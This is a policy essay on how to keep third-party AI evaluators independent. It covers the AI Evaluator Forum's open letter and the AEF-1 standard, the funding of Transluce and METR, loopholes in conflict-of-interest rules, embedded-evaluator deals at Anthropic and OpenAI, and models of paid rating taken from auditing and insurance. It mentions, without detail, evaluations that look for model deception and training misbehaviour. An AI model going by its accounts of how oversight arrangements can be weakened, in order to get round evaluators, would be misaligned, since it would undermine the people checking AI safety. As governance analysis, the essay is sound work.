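If a manufacturer's software rejects every score that a seller gives its own product, the manufacturer still needs a score from someone else. One option is an organisation that earns nothing from the agent's success. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September from the AI Evaluator Forum, applies a version of this argument to frontier AI companies. The Forum is a network of research groups that test AI systems. More than 100 people signed the letter at first, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The number later passed 200, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, the non-profit that founded and chairs the Forum.

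The letter concerns embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had pledged that month to bring some in. Later in September, executives of six companies signed a voluntary document that included a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). But CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to. Until those terms are settled, a company can describe almost any outsider as independent.

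### The letter's terms

Under the letter, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it. The evaluator should refuse any payment or reward that depends on its findings, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce its conflicts of interest.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. The letter's rule on other business would have let Andersen audit Enron or advise it, but not both. Applied to agents, the rule would exclude a firm that tests a purchasing agent and also sells security software to the agent's developer. It would also be awkward for AIUC, which sells insurance on the agents it certifies. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani signed the letter, but he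 did so in a personal capacity, and the letter's terms cover only frontier companies.

The letter doesn't forbid fees. An evaluator may take a flat payment from the company it assesses, provided the amount doesn't depend on the verdict. This leaves the problem of repeat business. Suppose an evaluator earns a fee F for each assessment and a satisfied client returns nine times out of ten. The expected income from that client, including the current fee, is

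F / (1 − 0.9) = 10F

If the next contract is worth ten times the evaluator's fee for one assessment, and an honest but harsh verdict cuts the chance of winning it from 90% to 60%, the evaluator loses three times that fee in expected income. This happens even though no clause in the contract ties payment to the findings.

The letter partly addresses this point. It calls for protection against retaliation, including reliable funding for evaluators after they publish unflattering findings, but it doesn't specify where the money would come from.

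Under the proposal, companies would also embed several evaluator organisations with different expertise and let them report their disagreements. Companies could redact findings only for a limited time, to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Evaluators would have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

The access term matters less for an agent that anyone can buy. The redaction term fits agents well because it would let a developer temporarily withhold the text of a working attack, but not the fact that the attack worked.

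### What AEF-1 requires

The letter cites AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a standard that the Forum published in December 2025, as an example of how to define such terms. The standard includes a checklist.

Section 2.2 sets the condition that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The provider is the company whose system is being tested. A marketplace's in-house laboratory fails this condition when it scores the marketplace's own agent, even if its staff are honest, but passes when it scores the rival's agent, because the marketplace doesn't provide that one.

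Under requirement 2.3, evaluators must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. Under section 2.4, they must disclose potential conflicts relevant to the particular evaluation, including any stake that a competitor of the provider holds in the evaluator and any staff who work for the provider or a direct competitor at the time. An evaluator with a conflict can meet the standard as long as it discloses the conflict, but one under the provider's control cannot.

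*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions for testing. The evaluator needs at least open-ended query access, meaning it can put any question or task to the system, and ideally access to the system's internals. It also needs time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and freedom to choose the scope, the methods and how to present the results. A demonstration version of the purchasing agent that handles only ten sample price lists would presumably not meet these conditions.

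The evaluator fills in the checklist and can publish it with the results, so readers can quickly see which conditions the evaluation met. The Forum names three early adopters, all founding members of the Forum: Transluce, the biosecurity group SecureBio, and METR, a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents.

These groups also helped write the standard. A reference in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and Samira Nedungadi among the standard's writers, and the letter's list of signatories gives their employers as Transluce, METR and SecureBio respectively. Tumeryk has a similar role at RiskRubric, but it sells assessments, whereas neither METR nor Transluce has charged for the evaluations it publishes. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the European AI Office has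 endorsed AEF-1's key provisions.

Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator who already has access. In twelve African evaluation projects, they found that groups that designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access achieved at most partial independence. Public money alone did not solve this. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by government institutes, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models.

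An evaluator of purchasing agents would face the same difficulty if it could test them only in a practice environment that the marketplace runs. The marketplace would neither pay the evaluator nor own any part of it, but could end the testing at any time.

### How Transluce and METR handle money

Transluce wrote its *Independence and Transparency Policy* to meet requirement 2.3. According to the policy, 6% of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves. It had done no paid evaluations by November 2026, when it last updated the policy.

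People at two of the companies that Transluce might evaluate supplied 38% of its income. Their donations are a looser tie than a fee, because neither company can cancel them, and employees who fund an outside evaluator may well want it to be tough on their employer. But the donors presumably own shares in their companies, so a finding that badly damaged Anthropic would leave some of Transluce's largest donors with less to give.

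Transluce bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating that developer's systems. The rule covers interests held through a spouse or dependant. With each evaluation of a particular system, Transluce discloses whether it has received money from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees. Transluce itself owns no shares in AI developers.

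Transluce's policy would allow it to accept payment from developers for evaluations or products, within limits. Transluce already offers Docent, a tool for analysing how agents behave. If a frontier company became a major Docent customer, Transluce could comply with its own policy by disclosing the revenue, but would probably break the letter's rule against other significant business.

METR has stricter rules about money. Apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, it relies on donations, and it accepts none from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It used to be more permissive. In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

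METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It does accept significant free model use from AI companies for evaluations, engineering and research. Adan and colleagues say such credits give an evaluator only partial control over its resources, because the provider can withdraw them. An evaluator could avoid this tie by paying the ordinary price for most agents on sale, but that would be expensive at METR's scale of testing.

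METR has published unwelcome findings despite these ties. In May 2026, it judged that a section of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence about the level of risk (METR, 2026). This shows that an evaluator can criticise a company it depends on for access, but not whether METR would have been harsher without that dependence.

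METR published a larger assessment of Anthropic in November. Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic supplied internal data and let METR interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give.

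Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had complete independence in its conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The letter would allow redactions for some such reasons, but only temporarily. McCandlish described METR's work as separate from Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

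### Bak-Coleman's objections

Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the Forum's members only appear independent. According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight, previously worked at OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy. Longview's pooled funds also support METR. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if BP and Shell had a similar relationship with a supposedly independent environmental group.

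The comparison is a good argument about public trust, but it is weak evidence that any verdict was wrong. Much of Bak-Coleman's argument is about trust, and it borrows a test from METR's own conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have materially less trust in the assessment. A donor's AI shares could reduce trust that much even if the donor had never spoken to an evaluator.

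The only reply Bak-Coleman reports came from people involved in the project, who pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a second and more specific post written in response and dated 3 December, looks for loopholes in the standard.

The clearest loophole is in the checklist question on employment, which covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the provider last month, just finished a consulting contract there or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman is right about the wording of the question, but section 2.4's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts would arguably cover a job offer. An evaluator who only works through the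 checklist could miss it.

Bak-Coleman's cases vary in strength. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. However, METR reported the talks in the disclosures section of its report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. It is also unclear which way the talks might have biased the result. A finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed could impress investors before the company's stock market listing, but it could also alarm people worried about safety.

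Tom Cunningham's case supports the objection better. Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on a report evaluating OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found no mention of the earlier job in the report's checklist. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and is listed as a contributor on the system card for its model GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the model. Bak-Coleman does not say whether that report disclosed the connection.

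Another loophole is that Section 2.2 rules out control by the provider but not by its rivals, so OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the stake alone would not disqualify Goodfire.

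Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so the case illustrates how the loophole could matter but isn't evidence that anyone has abused it. The open letter is stricter than AEF-1 here because it says that embedded evaluators should not be owned or governed by any frontier company, although a small investor may have no role in governance.

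This gap is the most serious one for agent scores. A marketplace's scores put agents side by side, so a low score for one can win sales for another, whereas an assessment of OpenAI doesn't necessarily rank it against Anthropic. The marketplace's laboratory could mark down a rival and still meet the control condition each time. A score issuer should therefore apply the rule to every seller in the ranking. American heart associations have a milder remedy in their rules for medical guidelines, which let a panellist with a tie to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

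Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is too lenient about family and friends, since none of its specific checklist questions would reveal that an evaluator had given shares in the provider to a sister. An evaluator could address this by asking staff about close relatives as well as spouses and dependants, though a form can't cover every friendship.

One objection to donor funding is that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Under Transluce's policy, a donor counts as a developer employee only if they worked for a developer at the time of the gift, so someone who left Anthropic in January with a large shareholding and donated in March would not appear in the 32%. METR names many of its donors, but its funding page does not list their investments. An evaluator could ask anyone who supplies more than, say, 5% of its revenue to declare any shares in the companies it assesses.

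The threat of losing future access is harder to remove. The protections proposed in the letter cover retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding, but a company that dislikes a report can still choose not to invite its writers back. An agent's developer has less power to withhold access, unless its terms of sale forbid testing.

### Paying evaluators without letting sellers choose them

Donations are unlikely to pay for scoring ordinary agents. METR's donors support work on the loss of human control over AI, but few people will donate to find out whether a purchasing agent orders the wrong bearings. An evaluator that can't cover its costs with donations needs income that no single seller controls.

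Koivula and Tlaie take the German inspection bodies known as TÜV as their model. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Businesses in such an association can pay for inspection collectively, so an inspector who condemns one boiler doesn't lose all their income.

The levy on sales that could pay for retests would spread the cost in the same way. If a marketplace sells $40 million worth of agents a year, a levy of 0.5% raises $200,000, enough for 100 retests at $2,000 each. But if the marketplace's own agent accounts for 60% of sales, the marketplace supplies 60% of the fund, and the evaluator may still fear losing that money. The levy therefore has to be compulsory, and someone other than the marketplace has to hold the fund. A marketplace can impose those terms on its partners, but it will probably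 accept them itself only if the law requires it or large buyers press for it.

Public funding lets evaluators work without sellers' money. METR already receives support from the UK's AI Security Institute, in addition to its European contract. However, governments are more likely to pay for testing dangerous capabilities than for scoring spare-parts agents, and politicians can put pressure on a publicly funded evaluator or cut its budget. In the United States, NPR reports that the September document signalled no government regulation of AI for the time being, so a compulsory levy or a large public programme seems unlikely there soon.

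Random assignment takes the choice of evaluator away from the seller, whoever pays. The body that holds the fund keeps a list of qualified evaluators and draws one at random for each job. Researchers have tried this with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under random assignment, an evaluator is as likely to get the next job after a harsh verdict as after a lenient one, so the loss of three fees in the earlier example falls to zero. This works only if sellers have no say over the list and can't reward evaluators with other contracts.

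The drawback is that evaluators differ in strictness. Suppose their scores for the same agent vary with a standard deviation of four points. If two equally safe agents get different evaluators, the standard deviation of the gap between their scores is

4 × √2 ≈ 5.7 points

That is close to the seven-point gap between the manufacturer's two purchasing agents, so the random choice of evaluator could decide the sale. The fund could instead draw one evaluator for all purchasing agents and a new one each year. It could also send a few agents to two evaluators to measure how much stricter one is than the other.

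### What a score issuer would have to disclose

Evaluators often leave out what readers need to judge their independence. *Audit Cards* (2025) identifies six subjects that an evaluation report should cover: who the auditors are, the scope, the methods, access to resources, the integrity of the process and how others can review the evaluation. Most of the reports it examined omitted important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest or level of access. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default and, where feasible, enough detail for others to repeat the evaluation.

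An evaluator that charges fees can meet part of this standard. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and safeguards* describes the school's rules for assessing AI products. Under these rules, fees don't depend on favourable findings, and assessors fix the scoring criteria before they see any output. Applicants can correct factual errors but don't control the ratings.

For a deployed agent, the letter and AEF-1, with the worst loopholes closed, would lead to disclosures like these.

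| Subject | What the score issuer would publish |
|---|---|
| Control | Who owns and governs the issuer and the evaluator, including stakes held by any seller in the ranking |
| Income | The share of revenue from each seller, its employees and major donors who own its shares |
| Other business | Consulting, software or insurance sold to any of those sellers |
| Staff | Work for a seller in the past four years, current job talks, and shares held by staff or close relatives |
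| Access | The version tested, the logs and instructions seen, any free use, and who could have ended the testing |
| Editorial control | Who read the draft, and which passages the seller had removed and why |
| Method | The tests, number of attempts, judge and weights, and when the issuer fixed them |

The disclosures about control, income and staff must cover the evaluator as well as the issuer, because a non-profit issuer such as RiskRubric's may rely on commercial testers. In the manufacturer's case, the marketplace could publish every item in the table and still fail AEF-1 when it scored its own agent, because disclosing control does not remove it.

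An issuer would also need to publish the main items in machine-readable form. The manufacturer could then reject any score if a seller in the ranking controls its issuer or evaluator, or provides more than 10% of either's revenue. The 10% limit would be arbitrary, and a strict limit might leave the manufacturer with no scores for some agents.

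## The case for paid raters bound by rules

Testing is expensive, so a manufacturer that refuses every score a seller paid for will find that many agents have no score at all. If a marketplace lists 10,000 agents and each needs four retests a year at $2,000 per test, the retests cost $80 million a year. Donors and buyers are unlikely to cover that, but sellers will, since a good score helps them sell agents. People who favour paid rating accept that sellers will pay and try to control the raters instead.

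Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* makes this case by pointing to older industries. Manufacturers pay for the tests that earn their toasters the UL safety mark, yet shoppers trust it. Testing, inspection and certification is an industry worth more than $400 billion. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, thinks AI evaluation could grow in the same way if it had codes of conduct on independence, standards of practice, accreditation and clear liability. It has almost none of these now. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says clients can't tell which evaluators are able to do the work. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN concedes that a business whose clients pay for verdicts will always look partial, and wants accreditors to oversee it. Both men work for companies that sell assessments, so they would profit from a larger market but would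 also have to follow the rules.

### What keeps a paid rater honest

In the earlier example of an evaluator that depends on repeat business, an honest but harsh verdict cost it three fees in expected income. Accreditation can outweigh that loss. Suppose an accreditor rechecks some verdicts and withdraws the evaluator's accreditation if it finds a false pass. An evaluator with N regular clients, each worth ten fees, would then lose 10 × N fees. If q is the chance that the accreditor catches a false pass, honesty pays when

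q × 10N > 3, or q > 0.3 / N

An evaluator with 100 clients has a reason to be honest even if the accreditor catches only one false pass in 300. For an evaluator with three clients, the accreditor would have to catch one in ten, and for an evaluator with a single client, nearly one in three. Accreditation therefore works best on large raters with many small clients, which is roughly the opposite of the market for evaluating frontier models.

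The calculation assumes that the accreditor can recognise a false pass. If an agent resisted 200 attacks and then obeyed the next one, its evaluator may just have been unlucky. The accreditor must also be willing to use its power. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four firms were left to audit most large companies, and a regulator that removed one of them would leave three.

Liability is harder to set. EU law lets investors and issuers claim damages from a credit rating agency that breaks certain rules intentionally or through gross negligence, if the breach affected the rating. Nobody has settled what an evaluator owes when an AI product passes its tests and then causes harm. Fathom warns that open-ended liability keeps evaluators out of the market, and this seems right for agents that can spend a customer's money. A small laboratory that charges $2,000 for a test can't guarantee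 every order the agent places, but capping its liability at $2,000 would do little to deter careless testing.

Competition is the least reliable of the three because it rewards raters for giving paying customers what they want, and a seller who pays for a rating wants a high score. Competition makes raters stricter only if the people who rely on the scores choose the rater.

### Credit bureaus and bond raters

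The draft standard AGTP-TRUST models the scoring of AI agents on consumer credit scoring. Credit bureaus such as Experian, Equifax and TransUnion collect a person's payment records from many creditors, use a proprietary formula to calculate a score, and supply it to lenders. Several bureaus may score the same person differently, and each lender picks the bureau it trusts. Hood invites the existing bureaus to score agents in the same way. The standard would fix how networks identify agents, record evidence and exchange scores, while each "trust provider" kept its own formula. The bureaus could reuse their systems for collecting data and settling disputes, and would not need to install the new protocol themselves.

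The comparison is weak on the question of who pays. Credit bureaus earn most of their scoring income from lenders, who lose money on loans if they trust inflated scores. Borrowers can't switch to a more lenient bureau. Bond raters such as Moody's also grade borrowers, but the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating and can choose another rater next time. Hood's table comparing people and agents has six rows, from identifiers to the number of providers, and none covers payment.

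An agent scoring service could work like a credit bureau, with the manufacturer subscribing, or like a bond rater, with the agent's developer ordering the score. The history of bond rating suggests a move towards charging developers. Bond raters used to sell their ratings to investors but began charging issuers around 1970, and one common explanation is that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying. A score that travels with an agent's identity and is open to every gateway is even easier to use for free.

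The evidence about borrowers also differs from the evidence about agents. Creditors report missed payments that cost them money, and people default often enough for a bureau to check its formula against millions of outcomes. The evidence about an agent comes partly from the seller's own logs, and a buyer may never notice a hijacked order. An agent can also change more abruptly than a borrower, because its developer can change the model overnight.

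Hood works at Nomotic, which sells governance software for AI agents. The June version of the draft reserves financial transactions for agents in its top tier, which requires a package format called ".nomo". The manufacturer's purchasing agent would need that format to pay a supplier. Nomotic plausibly stands to gain if agent networks adopt the draft, though companies often write the standards for their own line of business, and sometimes write them well.

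### Anthropic and Accenture

The largest paid arrangement so far is for evaluating frontier models. On 18 September 2026, the same day as the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on independence, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

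Anthropic pays Accenture directly for in-house AI safety evaluation, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes its view that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic had already proposed this in a policy framework in June. Anthropic justified paying in the meantime by saying the work was important and urgent. That is a fair reason to begin with direct payment, but it doesn't set a date for ending it.

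Accenture and Anthropic have business ties beyond the fee. In December 2025, they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Anthropic's model Claude, and Anthropic (2025) expected about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on Claude. Amodei said that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Claude Code and called this "our largest ever deployment", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). The companies also planned joint products for finance, health care and the public sector. By March 2026, Accenture expected its work with newer AI and data partners, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir, to more than double in the coming year, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026).

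Unlike a small laboratory with one big client, Accenture could afford to lose the evaluation contract. An investment of $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, while Accenture took in $18 billion in a single quarter. Even if Anthropic's fees were of the same order as that investment, they would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue. But the joint business may be worth far more than the evaluation, and a report that Claude was unsafe would damage a product that 30,000 of Accenture's staff are learning to install.

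Accenture would also suffer from a false pass, because its own developers use Claude Code and its clients would blame it if a system it had installed went wrong. It therefore has good reason to find faults and report them to Anthropic, but much less reason to publish them.

The deal is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to name more evaluators and that Accenture would work for other developers. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funds. A second evaluator with different backers could contradict Accenture, and this may be the most useful protection in the arrangement. The Forum's letter would still exclude Accenture from the role because of its other business with Anthropic.

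Buyers of ordinary agents will face the same conflict, because the consultants who know enough to test a purchasing agent often earn money by installing it.

### The terms of OpenAI's assessments

OpenAI's programme shows how much control a company can have over an evaluator it doesn't pay. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether models deceive their developers) and Goodfire (which analyses models' inner workings).

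The terms of the Transluce pilot, which runs for six weeks from early December, are the easiest to examine because Transluce published them in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

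Two terms soften this. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give the complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is useful, but the committee can't do much for the public if it stays silent.

Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

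METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will monitor training runs and help debug them, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned it down. Its work may well make the models safer, but a firm that helps build a product is badly placed to evaluate it.

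Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it, or let OpenAI set different terms for each assessor. OpenAI answers in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The four teams have different jobs and need different things, which partly justifies the different terms, but the veto over publication is harder to defend on those grounds.

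The Transluce pilot would not break a rule that covered only fees. For a deployed agent, the risk comes from similar conditions on publishing. A marketplace could offer an unpaid tester every log of its purchasing agent on condition that the marketplace approves the final score.

Contracts of this kind will soon become more common, because the six companies that signed September's voluntary White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord also doesn't set detailed technical standards for the audits or name the auditors, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*.

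### Rules for paid raters in other industries

Lawmakers and standards bodies have often set rules for evaluators who are paid by the clients they evaluate. Most let the clients keep paying but restricted what else the evaluators may sell, own or do.

| Rules | Main restrictions | What they would forbid for agent scores |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, on audits of very large online platforms | No related non-audit services for 12 months before and after the audit; no more than ten consecutive years; no fee that depends on the result | Repairing an agent's defences in spring and scoring it in autumn |
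| ISO/IEC 17065, on bodies that certify products | The certifier may not design, make, install, distribute or maintain the product, or offer consultancy to its clients | A marketplace certifying any agent it sells |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, on company auditors | No bookkeeping, design of financial systems, internal audit or certain other services for audit clients | Running a seller's internal tests and then scoring the agent |
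| EU rules on credit rating agencies | No advice to rated companies on their structure or activities; no new rating where a 10% owner of the agency also owns 10% of the rated company | Scoring the agents of a company with the same large shareholder |
| EU rules on ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters | No consulting by the company that issues the ratings | Selling safety advice and trust scores from one company |

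The Digital Services Act makes platforms pay for their own audits, so Anthropic's direct payment would not disqualify Accenture. The 12-month rule might not disqualify it either, because the rule covers services sold to the audited company, and Accenture mostly sells services built on Claude to other businesses. But the Act also requires auditors to have no conflicts of interest with the platform, and it's hard to see how a partner with joint products would meet that condition.

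The American rules make a more useful distinction. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's independence rules, an auditor can be an ordinary customer of the company it audits but, apart from its professional services, can't have any other direct business relationship with it. Accenture's use of Claude Code would probably be acceptable on this test if it bought the product on normal terms, but the joint products would not be. A score issuer could adopt the same distinction, since any tester of office agents probably uses some of them.

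ISO/IEC 17065 is the strictest on marketplaces. It bars distributors from certifying, so the marketplace in the manufacturer's example could certify neither its own agent nor the rival's. AEF-1 would let the marketplace's laboratory score the rival's agent, so the ISO rule closes the gap that worried Bak-Coleman. But the standard binds only bodies that claim to follow it, and a marketplace can avoid it by calling its verdict a score rather than a certification.

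Corporate structure matters under several of these rules. The ISO ban covers the certifier, the rest of its legal entity and any organisation it controls, but not automatically its parent. If Faculty were a separate company, it might qualify as long as the people who made its certification decisions stayed out of Accenture's Claude business and the people in that business stayed out of certification decisions. The ESG rules similarly apply to the company that issues the ratings, so a sister company may still sell consulting. This separation stops consultants from changing a verdict, but it doesn't address the influence of a parent that sets both companies' budgets.

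None of the five removes the attraction of repeat business, though the ten-year limit reduces it slightly. If the client worth ten fees in the earlier example had to leave after ten assessments, its expected value at the start would be

F × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 6.5F

A limit of three assessments would bring it down to 2.7F. But agents change often, and an evaluator that leaves after three rounds takes with it much of what it has learned about the product. Under a different rule, credit raters in the EU must publish the names of rated companies that provide more than 5% of their annual revenue, so readers can see where pressure would come from. A score issuer could copy this rule at little expense.

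Each of these regimes also has an enforcer. The EU's securities regulator supervises credit and ESG raters, and a public board inspects American auditors. No comparable body supervises issuers of agent scores.

### Licensed verification organisations

One proposal to fill that gap is to use independent verification organisations. A government would decide what outcomes AI products must achieve and license private organisations to check them. Developers would choose and pay a licensed organisation, and the organisations would compete on price and the quality of their tests. The government would check their work and could withdraw their licences. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a system of this kind in 2019, called "regulatory markets".

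A private organisation can rewrite a red-team test every time attackers find a new trick, which a legislature can't do, and it can pay the salaries that good testers command. But a licensing authority needs to be able to recognise a bad test. If it lacks the staff to do that, q in the earlier formula is close to zero, and developers will drift towards the organisation that passes the most products.

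A California bill, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general designate private certifiers and would have given developers of certified products some protection in lawsuits over injuries. It stalled in a state senate committee in 2025. Legal protection encourages developers to seek a certificate, but it also weakens their reason to be careful. In the earlier example, a faulty agent cost buyers $5 per order and earned the seller $2. A seller that has to cover half of the buyers' losses loses 50 cents per order and has to fix the fault. If a certificate reduced that share to a fifth, the seller would earn $1 per order and could leave the fault unfixed. This protection is worth granting only if the tests catch most such faults before certification.

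Licensing is still only a proposal for most of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) observed in September that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. It calls for a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and fund them. This would change how evaluators are paid as well as the rules they follow, which is more than most supporters of paid rating think necessary.

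### Certificates from an insurer

AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1, is already in use and covers deployed agents, so it doesn't need to be adapted from frontier models. The outside auditor reviews an agent's production code, settings and logs. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* reports that AIUC's own technical tests number about 5,000 per agent, with AI helping to run and analyse them and people making the final check. In November 2026 the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced that it had become one of the few fully accredited auditors, after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, which sells AI for customer service. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, has also announced a collaboration with AIUC.

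AIUC is thus both the accreditor and the tester. Under ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, an accreditor may not offer the kinds of assessment it accredits others to perform. That rule matters here because if Sensiba thought AIUC's tests were too weak, it would have to tell the company that decides whether Sensiba keeps its accreditation. Letting an outside body accredit the auditors would fix this conflict without changing the insurance.

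There are career ties too. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist was an early employee of Anthropic, whose models power many agents, and Dattani was METR's chief operating officer. Bak-Coleman lists Dattani as a current METR board member and a former founding adviser to Transluce. Past jobs are fairly weak evidence of bias. Any shares the founders kept from those jobs would matter more, and AIUC could disclose them.

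Supporters think the insurance makes up for all this. Neely (2026) argues in *AIUC $40m* that an underwriter who puts a price on data leaks and hijacked agents will discipline companies faster than any framework document, so that "the premium becomes the audit". But while AIUC loses money on false passes, it also earns money from selling cover and certificates.

Suppose the insurer earns $50,000 for certifying an agent and $30,000 for a year's cover of $1 million. Leaving aside other costs, it makes money on insurance alone if the chance of a full claim is below 3%. With the certification fee included, it makes money up to

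($50,000 + $30,000) / $1,000,000 = 8%

The fee therefore gives the insurer a reason to certify agents with risks between 3% and 8%, which an ordinary insurer would refuse at that premium. If the same agent had $10 million of cover for $300,000, the fee would raise the limit only from 3% to 3.5%.

An insurer can also accept a dangerous agent and charge more, which is sound business but means that two agents with the same certificate may carry very different risks. The manufacturer would learn more from the premium per dollar of cover than from the certificate, at least where the policies have the same terms. If AIUC published that figure, buyers would have something close to a trust score backed by the insurer's own money.

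The cover also has to be large enough to matter. Neely repeats the claim that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. An insurer whose policy has a $1 million limit would pay half a percent of that, and the policy might exclude the event.

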